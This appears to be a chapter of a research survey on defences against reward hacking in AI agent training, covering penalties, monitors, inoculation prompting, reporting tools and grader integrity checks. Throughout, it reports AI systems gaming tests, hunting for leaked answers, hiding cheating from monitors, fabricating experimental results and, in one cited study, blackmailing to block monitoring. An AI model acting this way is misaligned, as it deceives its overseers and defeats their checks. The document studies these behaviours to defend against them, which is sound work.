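If the invoice team finds its agents switching between exploits, it needs a defence that works against more than one. It could lower the reward for anything that looks like cheating, limit how far training can change the agent, or change the agent's instructions and options.

### Penalising detected exploits

The most direct defence is to cut the reward for attempts that a detector flags. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code*, using the same kind of number puzzle as Ward and colleagues. The model submits the test file along with its answer, so it can cheat by making the test accept everything or by changing the target. The researchers can check every answer against the original puzzle, so they know which passes came from cheating.

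For a penalty *p*, the reward is:

- 1 if the answer passes the test and is correct
- 1 − *p* if it passes the test but is wrong
- 0 if it fails the test.

Khalifa and colleagues set the penalty *p* to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. A model that can solve a share *q* of the puzzles earns an average reward of *q* by working honestly and 1 − *p* by always cheating. Honest work therefore earns more only if *q* is above 75% for the smallest penalty, or 25% for the largest. Even the largest penalty leaves some incentive to cheat on a puzzle the model can't solve, because cheating earns 0.25 when caught and an honest failure earns nothing. Setting *p* to 1 would remove this incentive.

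The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. Reinforcement learning without a defence then raised its cheating rate to over 96%. Every penalty brought the rate below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles without cheating. Prompts that forbade tampering reduced cheating faster but damaged the model, which solved about 40% of puzzles with the milder prompt and none with the stricter one.

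Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles. This can't protect every model, though, because two of the eight that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat without seeing any examples.

The penalties also affected tasks outside the training environment. Khalifa and colleagues gave the model ordinary programming problems and measured what share of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by an exploit. As the penalty increased, HumanEval's share dropped from 0.38 to 0.15, while the share on LeetCodeDataset, which is harder, dropped from 0.14 to 0.03. On these problems the exploit was usually hard-coding, whereas in the puzzles the model had mostly overridden the test. The penalty therefore reduced a kind of cheating that had never been penalised,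 which is the opposite of displacement. But the share on HumanEval had been only 0.03 before this training, so even at 0.15 it was five times its original level.

These results depend on an unusually good detector. Cheating in the puzzle always involves editing a file in a forbidden way, which a simple comparison can find. The invoice team's script already catches altered tests this way, but the team has no equally reliable way to recognise an invented timing.

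### When the detector makes mistakes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared imperfect monitors in a single coding environment. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems where it could replace the function that tested its program, and repeated each experiment ten times. The monitors included a language model that judged each answer and a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity.

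Penalties from either monitor gave little protection, and most runs still ended in reward hacking. The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as the real monitors or better, although the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. Penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to hide its cheating, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how useful it will be.

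With the 90% simulated monitor, a model earns about 0.8 points on average by cheating and about 1.25 by working honestly if it solves 35% of the problems. By the same arithmetic, with a penalty of 3 points, cheating and honest work earn the same when the model solves 20% of the problems, which is about its starting rate. As with the invoice agent, a detector good enough for easy tasks may be too weak for hard ones.

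Easier problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where the model initially solved 49% of the problems. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Doubling the length of training on that set changed the results only slightly, so the easier problems didn't just delay hacking.

Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better but could make training collapse. When the penalty rose with the monitor's suspicion, up to twice the reward for a correct program, the model gave almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs. A developer who tracked only the exploit rate might mistake such a run for a success.

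Wong and colleagues then combined more sensitive monitors and easier problems with either a more capable judge or a probe that removed suspicious attempts from training instead of penalising them. They tested the combination in two new environments. In medical conversations, where the exploit was to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the improved judge cut the exploit rate by 23 percentage points without reducing performance. In short biographies, where the exploit was to invent facts, the improved judge cut the rate by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. No method stopped hacking in every environment without harming performance.

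Probes do better when developers already have examples of the exploit. When Wong and colleagues trained one on cheating from their first three coding runs, it suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. In earlier experiments in the same environment, none of the three runs with a penalty from a probe trained on known exploits ended in hacking. This suggests that a probe could help the invoice team against altered tests, which the team has seen many times, but might miss whatever exploits replace them.

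A probe's effectiveness also depends on how developers use it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compared subtracting a monitor's score from the reward with including the score directly in the quantity that training minimises. Subtracting the score from the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs. Most versions of the direct method eventually failed, including one that worked for about 300 steps. By step 720, none of the monitors used in the direct method could flag known examples of hacking at their original settings, even in runs where the model rarely cheated. This is another reason to keep a separate detector for measuring exploitation.

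### Staying close to a reference policy

A developer who can't recognise an exploit may still notice that the agent has started to behave unusually. Laidlaw and colleagues apply this idea in training by rewarding a high proxy score but subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Laidlaw explains that this is meant to keep the agent to situations and actions where the proxy still correlates with the true objective.

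Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let *D* measure how far the new policy has moved away from it. If both rewards are in units of their standard deviations under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

improvement in true reward ≥ (improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) / *r*

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy reward improves by one standard deviation. If *D* is 1, the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If *D* is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Developers can't observe the true reward, but they can train the agent to raise this lower limit.

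The chi-squared divergence, *D*, grows quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. For example, when *D* is computed only on whether the agent alters the tests, it is about 0.11 if the reference agent does so in 10% of attempts and the new agent in 20%. If the reference agent does so in only 1% of attempts and the new agent still in 20%, *D* is about 3.65. Adopting an exploit that the reference agent hardly ever uses therefore brings a large penalty.

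But *D* doesn't measure whether a behaviour is good. If the agent discovers a faster way of adding up invoices and its use rises from 1% to 20%, the penalty is the same as for an equal increase in altered tests. And if the reference agent already alters the tests in 30% of attempts, continuing at that rate incurs no penalty. The method works best when the reference policy is honest and fairly competent, and can be improved without changing its behaviour much.

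Most chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that for longer tasks, comparing the situations an agent reaches is better. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change, but over time it can take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

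The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in three simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy with no restraint | Usual penalty | Laidlaw's penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
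| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Laidlaw's penalty prevented the collapse in every case. In traffic and diabetes, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%, probably because the best policy there is very different from the reference. These figures are favourable because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer couldn't see the true reward.

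*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance language models lose under the usual penalty. In Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty reduced gaming of coding tests from 56.9% to 43.7%, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests also fell, from 37.1% to 34.8%. It lowered sycophancy, meaning agreement with users at the expense of accuracy, from 67.6% to 53.8%, while helpfulness dropped by 9 points. Limits on training had similarly modest effects on loophole-finding in SocioHack.

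### Auditing high scores

Beigi and colleagues proposed a more selective defence for cases where the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to score answers. Their team includes the three researchers who left one exploit open in each copy of a model.

A high score can't by itself show whether an answer is honest. The researchers collected 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all scoring above 0.85. The genuine answers averaged 0.91 and the exploitative ones 0.89, so any cut-off low enough to keep most of the genuine answers would also let through most of the exploits. The researchers chose the two groups to have similar scores, so the test doesn't show how often such overlap occurs, but it does show that other information can separate the answers when the score can't. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave the genuine answers an average of 0.78 and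 the exploits 0.34. A classifier that read the reward model's internal activity gave them 0.89 and 0.21.

That classifier is the auditor in Adversarial Reward Auditing, which has two stages:

1. A "hacker" model learns to get high scores from the reward model without arousing the auditor's suspicion. Meanwhile, the auditor learns to tell the hacker's suspicious answers from ones that people preferred. It also keeps practising on old exploits that it found difficult, so that it doesn't forget them.
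2. The developers stop training the auditor and use it to train the model they actually want. They multiply each answer's score by the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, raised to a power. A higher power punishes suspicion more severely.

With the chosen settings, genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward and exploitative ones kept 5–7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, gaming of coding tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers, without an auditor, left gaming at 32.3%. Even the best method left gaming several times more common than before reinforcement learning, when the rate was 3.8%.

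The method's main weakness is that the auditor may not recognise exploits unlike those it was trained on, including any that the real model discovers but the hacker didn't. In a test of transfer between tasks, an auditor trained on coding exploits reduced gaming from 61.3% to 19.6%, but one trained on sycophancy reduced it only to 48.2%. The invoice team also can't use the method with its current reward, which comes from a script that reads test results, because a script has no internal activity to audit. The team would first have to add a reward model, which could introduce new exploits.

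### Inoculation prompting

Cheating can spread beyond the task where a model learned it. When Beigi and colleagues trained a hacker model only on coding, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a more worrying case from 2025, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and fake agreement with their developers' aims.

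Inoculation prompting prevented this spread most reliably of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. During training, developers add a line to the prompt that says the exploit is acceptable, or even asks for it, and they remove the line before using the model. The reward stays the same, so the model still has an incentive to cheat during training. Developers hope the model will learn to cheat when someone permits it, without coming to treat cheating as normal or as part of a generally harmful character.

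Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The models learned to cheat almost every time. Without inoculation, they also became more likely to misbehave elsewhere, for example by blackmailing someone to block a new monitoring system. With inoculation, their scores for wider misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

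The researchers then tried to give the model the same idea before reinforcement learning. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. A model's stated attitude to cheating is therefore weak evidence of how further training will change it.

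According to Jose and Stastny, a replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Golechha and colleagues agree that their inoculation results are hard to interpret because rates of misbehaviour were low and error bars were wide. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a case where cheating didn't lead to severe misbehaviour. It also notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues had success with two other remedies, preventing the reward hacking and giving the model varied safety training.

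Inoculation can also reduce the original exploit once developers remove the inoculation line. In the *Countdown-Code* puzzles, models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the line and hardly ever without it. Honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered, as expected when a model spends its training attempts cheating. In the earlier round of tests on Qwen3-4B, some runs ended with little cheating, while others kept almost all of it.

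The wording of the added line also matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that only prompts mentioning the unwanted behaviour prevented its wider effects. A line that permits the invoice agent to alter tests might therefore do nothing about invented timings. Anthropic notes that effective prompts can be hard to choose in advance, and that more training sometimes weakens their effect.

The suppressed behaviour can also return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that it could be brought back by prompts similar to the inoculation prompt, some harmless prompts, and some prompts with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the most effective triggers put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. Developers who test an inoculated model only with their usual prompt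 could miss the behaviour. The invoice team would also need to try instructions that real users might give, such as a demand to get the tests passing at any cost.

### Giving agents a way to report a broken task

Sometimes an agent can't pass honestly because the tests are wrong. Penalising exploits doesn't fix the tests, but the agent could report them. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tested this in August 2026 by giving agents a tool for reporting suspected faults to an independent authority. The experiment combined the tool with the written policy against hard-coding and test editing, with 360 attempts for each combination.

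| Share of attempts with reward hacking | No policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

A single sentence in the prompt forbidding reward hacking reduced its rate only to 16.9%. With both the tool and the policy, hard-coding fell from 50 cases to 4 and test editing from 35 to 15, so agents didn't switch from one form of cheating to the other. The share of problems they solved correctly hardly changed, from 50.6% without either measure to 52.5% with both.

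Across all the experiment's conditions, the agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of attempts, but mentioned one in the submitted answer in only 12%. Of the 154 reports they made with the reporting tool, 153 identified the actual fault, and only two of those attempts also involved cheating. An agent willing to report a fault may have been unlikely to cheat anyway, so the lower cheating rates in the groups with the tool are better evidence that reporting replaced cheating.

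Some of that reduction may have come from the instructions rather than the tool, because the prompt also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests. Google's two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases of cheating, and one of them cheated more often with the tool alone than with neither measure. A reporting tool also helps less when the task is sound but the agent finds it difficult.

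The experiment used finished models, but developers could reward reporting during training. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI's plans after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Rewarding every report of a broken task would turn reporting into another proxy. Suppose the invoice team gave 0.5 points for each report. On tasks that the agent can complete only 40% of the time, it would earn more by calling every task broken than by trying to do the work. The team could reward only reports that a person confirms, and mix tasks with planted faults among sound ones to measure how often the agent reports each kind.

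## Integrity checks on the task environment and the grader

Penalties, monitors and reporting tools make exploits less attractive but leave them available. Developers can also remove exploits with integrity checks, which protect or verify the task environment, the grader or the steps an agent must carry out. The table lists these checks in a sensible order.

| Step | What it closes | What it misses |
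|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the agent can read and change | Nothing by itself | Anything the developers don't know is there |
| 2. Remove leaked answers | Copying an existing solution | Solutions the model remembers from its training |
| 3. Protect the tests | Editing or deleting tests, changing test settings | Hard-coding in files that the agent has to edit |
| 4. Grade in a separate environment | Tampering with libraries or programs on the agent's machine | Tricks inside the submitted work |
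| 5. Recompute results on hidden data | Hard-coded answers, invented measurements | Errors that the hidden data doesn't trigger |
| 6. Reject malformed output | Earning credit for actions that never ran | Wrong answers in the right format |
| 7. Search for remaining exploits | Whatever the search finds | Exploits the attacker doesn't think of |

The search comes last because an attacker would mostly rediscover known leaks if they hadn't been fixed first. If the search finds anything, the developers return to an earlier step.

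### What the agent can read and change

The invoice agent needs to change only the invoice program and the results file, but on an ordinary machine it could also change everything that affects the test run. It could also read the project's history, the installed packages and perhaps the internet. Developers tend to forget some of these routes, so it helps to know where agents look.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Gui had removed the later versions of each project, which would have contained the answer, and blocked network access. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models first searched the project's history for later versions. Some then read the internal storage of Git, the program that keeps the history, to find deleted versions. Others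 searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the project or the hidden tests. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that people often build benchmarks by copying a whole project and returning it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be in the copy.

Gui identified these attempts mainly from the commands the models ran, which can be ambiguous. The only behaviour flagged for Claude Opus 4.8 was looking through the installed packages during a task to repair a build system, and even Gui regarded that as ordinary engineering. Gui also counted browsing the project's full history with a routine command, or reproducing a fix from memory, as honest.

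### Removing leaked answers

Developers often make coding tasks by taking an old version of a real project and asking the agent to make a change that the project's programmers later made. A correct solution therefore already exists, and it may well be on the agent's machine.

In one early run reported in *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model training on several kinds of task at once used leaked code in 12.33% of its attempts to add features to software, and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. So at most 29% of these attempts earned a reward (12.33/42.84), and at most about 16% earned one without leaked code. A team that closes such a leak should expect its pass rate to fall sharply at first.

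In one task, the model copied the missing code from a leftover build folder, and in another it found a second copy of the source code. Zhang and colleagues removed these copies and the parts of the Git history that revealed fixes.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by Xiaomi on training its MiMo models, describes a more extensive clean-up. Xiaomi deleted build logs, grader outputs, compiled files and leftover code changes, and kept the Git history only up to the version the agent starts from. It also cleaned caches outside the project folder, but kept the third-party libraries an agent legitimately needs to rebuild the project offline.

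Xiaomi also blocked network access, because its models had downloaded newer releases of the software they were supposed to fix and read the answer there. General web access causes similar problems in evaluations. According to NIST, the US standards institute, Scale AI found that models scored about 15% lower when they couldn't reach Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.

Removing an answer doesn't stop a model from looking for it. When Gui tested the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model on a video-decoding task, it tried to fetch the fix over the network and searched the whole disk. Gui believes that models learn this habit in training environments that leak answers. That is plausible, since leaked answers earned rewards in Maco-RL, but Gui didn't compare models trained with and without leaks.

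### Protecting the tests and grading elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues restored the protected test files before scoring, so editing them had no effect on the score, whereas the invoice team's script compares the files. Restoring them also works against an agent that puts the originals back before submitting, provided the score comes from the developers' own run. An agent can still add its own tests when the task calls for them.

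Files other than the test files can also affect a test run. One exploit in Beigi's experiment was a configuration file that the testing tool loaded automatically. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the company Reflection describes its first open-weight model, mentions guards against this kind of exploit. On some tasks, these guards rejected unauthorised changes to the settings that select tests and to code that runs when a program loads a library.

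Reflection also graded Beam's work in a separate environment. The system extracted the code change the agent submitted, applied it to a clean copy of the project, and ran the tests there, so a tampered library on the agent's machine would have no effect on the result.

The submitted code still has to run in the new environment, and it can interfere with the grader from inside. EleutherAI is building a collection of 26 kinds of exploit, one of which targets a grader that computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program. The program can alter those inputs to change the expected answers. The grader should keep its own copy of the inputs and compute the answers where the submitted program can't reach them.

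Separate grading does not prevent hard-coding either, so Reflection had a model judge read the code and the grader for submissions that passed the tests, and gave no reward if the judge found a successful hack. A judge can catch exploits that nobody has listed, but it will make mistakes. The monitors that Wong and colleagues tested gave little protection when a model was trained against them.

### Recomputing results and rejecting malformed output

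A grader shouldn't accept a figure from the agent if it can calculate the figure itself. The invoice team has invoices the agent hasn't seen and takes its own timings, so it doesn't need the agent's results file. When recomputing a result would take too much time or compute, the team has to look for signs of fabrication instead.

It can be difficult to decide what to recompute. Some of MiMo's cybersecurity tasks ask for an input that triggers a particular known bug. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone doesn't show that the input triggered the right bug. An older method accepts an input if it crashes the original program but not the repaired one. However, if the repair was incomplete, this method rejects correct inputs because they crash both versions. The grader in *MiMo-V2.6* runs the input and checks that the error type and the function where it occurs match the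 original bug report. This check takes little compute and always gives the same verdict, but it would also accept an input that triggers a different bug of the same type in the same function.

Malformed output repeatedly caused problems in Maco-RL. The office tasks required the model to call tools, such as an email program, in a fixed format. A language model did part of the grading and was too lenient about failed calls. At training step 93, one attempt earned full reward even though the system had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. By step 95, every attempt at these tasks contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed.

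Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier copy of the model and subtracted 0.1 for each format error, but training degraded again at step 146. After they shortened the attempts, it collapsed at step 187. They then ended an attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call, and training remained stable until step 270. The earlier repairs stayed in place, so the last one may not account for all of the improvement. They also changed the grader to require evidence from the tools that an action had taken place.

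### Searching for remaining exploits

Before the main training run, Xiaomi ran a "hack agent" against its own environments. The agent tried exploits known from early experiments and looked for new ones. It found many that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training and that the clean-up had missed. Xiaomi closed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, this continued until the agent couldn't find a successful exploit in any environment.

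Xiaomi audited attempts throughout training and gave confirmed hacks no reward. These hacks stayed below 2% of attempts but didn't disappear. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a 1% rate would mean about 250 hacks per step.

Reflection's search focused on weak tests. A judge model wrote down what the task required before it saw the hidden tests or the correct solution. It then checked whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tried to write incomplete solutions that passed. An exploit counted only if an agent could discover it from the information the agent had.

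Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* measured how often a model could deliberately pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. It used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real projects. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct solution. A task counted as hackable only if a passing submission also behaved differently from the correct solution on some input.

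Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. One hack changed its behaviour when either of two specific test functions called it, and another set up encryption only for the exact file names in the test. Three more tasks looked hackable, but the attacker passed them only by submitting the correct solution. When Rajan withheld the 30 lines from the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing submissions matched the correct solution. The model may have remembered that solution, or fixing the bug may have been the shortest way to pass. Developers who count every successful attack as an exploit will therefore overestimate how weak their tests are.

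Two reasonable fixes may give different results on some obscure input, so a different result isn't always wrong. When only inputs that the bug report mentions are counted, Sonnet 4 hacked 8.2% of tasks.

Real training data contained similar problems. Rajan checked 873 attempts that had passed their tests, all from the training data for an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

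Weak tests may also inflate benchmark scores, though this is harder to show. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, agents' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of the gap arose because the hackable tasks were easier to pass by any means. When Rajan adjusted for this and pooled three rounds of attacks, a modest difference remained.

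### Testing a repair against the solution and the exploit

After finding an exploit, developers often ask a language model to write a test that blocks it. Rajan tried this on eight hackable tasks and had a judge model decide whether each new test would work. Rajan then ran the tests on the correct solution and on the exploit.

In a run that filtered the tests, 65 of the 105 with a clear result rejected the correct solution, for reasons such as a wrong file path or an expected answer that contradicted the documentation. The judge was little help in choosing between tests. Over four versions of the procedure, it declared 92 times that a test blocked an exploit, and Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running the code. Thirty of the 61 were wrong, because the test either rejected the correct solution (14 cases) or accepted both the solution and the exploit (16 cases).

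In the version without a filter, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of the eight tasks were repaired, but only one was. Filtering out the tests that failed the correct solution helped, but 16 of the judge's 42 checkable verdicts in the filtered versions were still wrong. The first edition of the paper reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired, and Rajan withdrew that result after running the tests.

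A repair to the tests needs to be run on both the correct solution and the exploit. Suppose an invoice program should add up the items, add 20% tax and round to the nearest penny. The exploit hard-codes the answers to the visible tests and returns zero for any other invoice. A model proposes three new tests, two of which use an invoice for three items at £19.99 each. The correct total is 3 × 19.99 × 1.2 = 71.964, which rounds to £71.96.

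| Proposed test | Correct program | Hard-coded program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new invoice totals £71.97 | Fails | Fails | Rejects honest work |
| An old invoice still has its original total | Passes | Passes | Blocks nothing |
| The new invoice totals £71.96 | Passes | Fails | Blocks the exploit |

The first test is wrong because its writer rounded the tax on each item, giving 3 × £23.99. It still blocks the exploit, so a team that ran it only on the hard-coded program would have accepted it. A team that ran the tests only on the correct program would have accepted the second test.

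Even the third test blocks only one version of the exploit. An agent that learns about the new invoice can store its total too, so the team should keep the test hidden or generate new invoices for each attempt.

The team also has to check that it is testing the right program. Two faults in Rajan's code produced no error messages. One supplied the wrong exploits, so 19 of the 20 that the new tests targeted differed from the confirmed ones. The other applied the parts of a code change that fitted and dropped the rest. Before running a new test, the invoice team could confirm that the hard-coded program still passes the old tests. A new test that crashes or doesn't run should count as a failed repair.

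With these checks in place, model-written repairs worked much better. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same agent's training data, Rajan later produced tests that accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong fix. The checks can also be cheap, as the model calls for the SWE-bench checks cost $14.36.

### When the checks reject honest work

Stricter checks can reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had checks that rejected correct solutions. Comparing every submission with the official fix can also be unfair. In 15 of the training attempts Rajan examined, the agent followed the bug report more closely than the official fix did.

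False rejections make cheating relatively more attractive. If new checks reject a tenth of the invoice agent's correct programs, its average score for honest work drops from 0.70 to 0.63, and the share of hard-coded attempts that the team has to catch rises from 26% to 34%.

Developers can use the same check to find both tests that are too weak and tests that are too strict. Xiaomi had an agent attempt each coding task four times, and a second agent compared the solutions with the instructions. The tests were probably too weak if the second agent judged a passing solution wrong, and probably too strict if it judged a failing solution right. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, another judge looked for tasks with several reasonable solutions, only some of which the tests accepted. Where practical, it wrote an alternative solution and ran it.

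Some tests give different results when nothing has changed. Reflection required the correct solution to each of its terminal tasks to pass all five runs, and a script that did nothing to fail all five. Xiaomi ran its coding tests eight times. These checks catch the least reliable tests, but a test that wrongly fails a correct solution 10% of the time would still have a 59% chance of going undetected in five runs and a 43% chance in eight.

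Reflection could discard doubtful tasks because it started with several million. A team with a few hundred tasks would have to repair most of the doubtful ones. Such a team might also prefer a check that sends suspicious attempts to a person over one that automatically scores them zero. For example, ending an attempt at the first malformed call stabilised Maco-RL, but it would also end an otherwise good attempt over a typing error.

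### What "no exploit found" means

A search that finds no exploits shows only that one attacker failed with the information and attempts it had, and a better attacker may succeed. Given the same instructions as Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs, compared with 11 for Sonnet 4. The three runs together covered 35 tasks, so each run missed at least six that the same model could hack. Without the excerpt from the correct solution, which an agent in training wouldn't see, the average share of tasks Sonnet 5.5 hacked fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

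Testing graders on correct outputs that have been deliberately damaged may also reveal errors that an attacker misses. Rajan had an agent attack 61 scientific tasks, and it passed none of them. But when Rajan damaged correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways, five graders accepted wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks when other entries were not numbers. The agent had attacked four of the five tasks these graders scored, without success.

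Even a large repair effort can leave many exploits. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks over 404 hours of engineering work. Rajan then attacked 100 of the tasks in the new version, once with the tests visible and once without, and hacked 23 of them.

Gui cites a 2026 post by the evaluation company Vals AI, *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*, that may also cast doubt on Xiaomi's result. Xiaomi released some of its training environments publicly, and if the post refers to tasks that the hack agent had cleared, the agent's search missed many leaked answers.

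A clean search is still useful because it removes the exploits that are easiest to find, which an agent would probably have found early in training. A useful record for the invoice team would state which model attacked, what it could see and how many times it tried. The team could then repeat the search during training with the latest version of its own agent, which may have learned exploits that the original attacker didn't find.

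## Detecting fabricated results

An agent can earn credit for invented work without tampering with the grader. Suppose the invoice developers have every integrity check in place. They now ask the agent for a written report on what made the program faster, and a language model scores the report. The judge works as the developers intended, but it receives only the report's text, where a made-up measurement can look the same as a real one.

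A few timings are easy to repeat, but the experiments behind one table in a research agent's paper may take days of computing time, and the paper may contain dozens of figures. Having a human or AI reviewer read and score the paper is easier than repeating the experiments, but the score then becomes a proxy for sound research.

### When a reviewer asks for more experiments

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe how this went wrong in a system they built. Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published paper and its code. It looks for an improvement, runs experiments until the new method beats the old one, and writes a paper about it. An AI reviewer then criticises the draft, and a writing agent revises it.

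The reviewer sometimes criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to measure how much it contributes. The writing agent often invented the missing studies instead of requesting them or admitting that they were missing, and the review score went up. The reviewer couldn't detect this because it had only the paper, not the result files. Developers who used such a score as a training reward would reinforce the fabrication.

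Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They told the writing agent not to invent data or results, even when the feedback asked for an experiment that the agent had no results for. They also gave it a structured summary of the real experiments, detailing each setting and its outcome. The summary was particularly important because the agent still tended to fabricate when it had the instruction but too little information about the real results. An agent told only not to fabricate still has to satisfy the criticism, and it can do so truthfully only if it has real results, such as ablations, to report.

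Neither remedy solved the problem. When the researchers compared three finished papers with the code and results, they found fabricated experiments in the ablation and analysis sections, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results. For one of the three projects, the versions that a separate AI reviewer scored at 6.25 and 6.50 contained more false numbers and claims than a version it scored at 6, so the researchers chose the lower-scoring paper. Miyai and colleagues don't report how often the agent fabricated before and after each remedy, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

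The agent also got round a fix for false citations. The developers had it fetch references from a scholarly database, but it sometimes wrote a new bibliography file and cited works from that instead. They then told it to use only the verified file. All the works cited in the three finished papers existed, although some of the citations were irrelevant.

### Tasks with no honest solution

It is hard to measure how often agents fabricate results, or how well a detector works, without knowing which results are false. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

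*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing coding problems and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might require a function to return 4 for some input while the test demands 5. The agent has instructions to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests are wrong. A correct program fails the altered test, so any pass reveals an exploit without a judge having to decide whether the agent cheated. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, the researchers also confirmed that the official solution and the unmodified code both failed the altered tests.

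GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one wrong answer in the tests, and 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of shorter, single-file problems that also had one wrong answer in the tests. When GPT-5 could stop and flag a task for a person, its pass rate on the tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced the pass rate of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. These models are more than a year old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

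The method is still useful, partly because every pass is a known exploit that developers can use to test a detector. Two Claude models, acting as monitors, caught 86–89% of the exploits on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed exploit, the agent had described following the wrong test as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

A failed attempt doesn't show that the agent was honest, since it may have tried to cheat and failed. Not every pass is deliberate, either. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the agents almost never passed, and most of the few passes seemed to come from programs written to handle unexpected tests.

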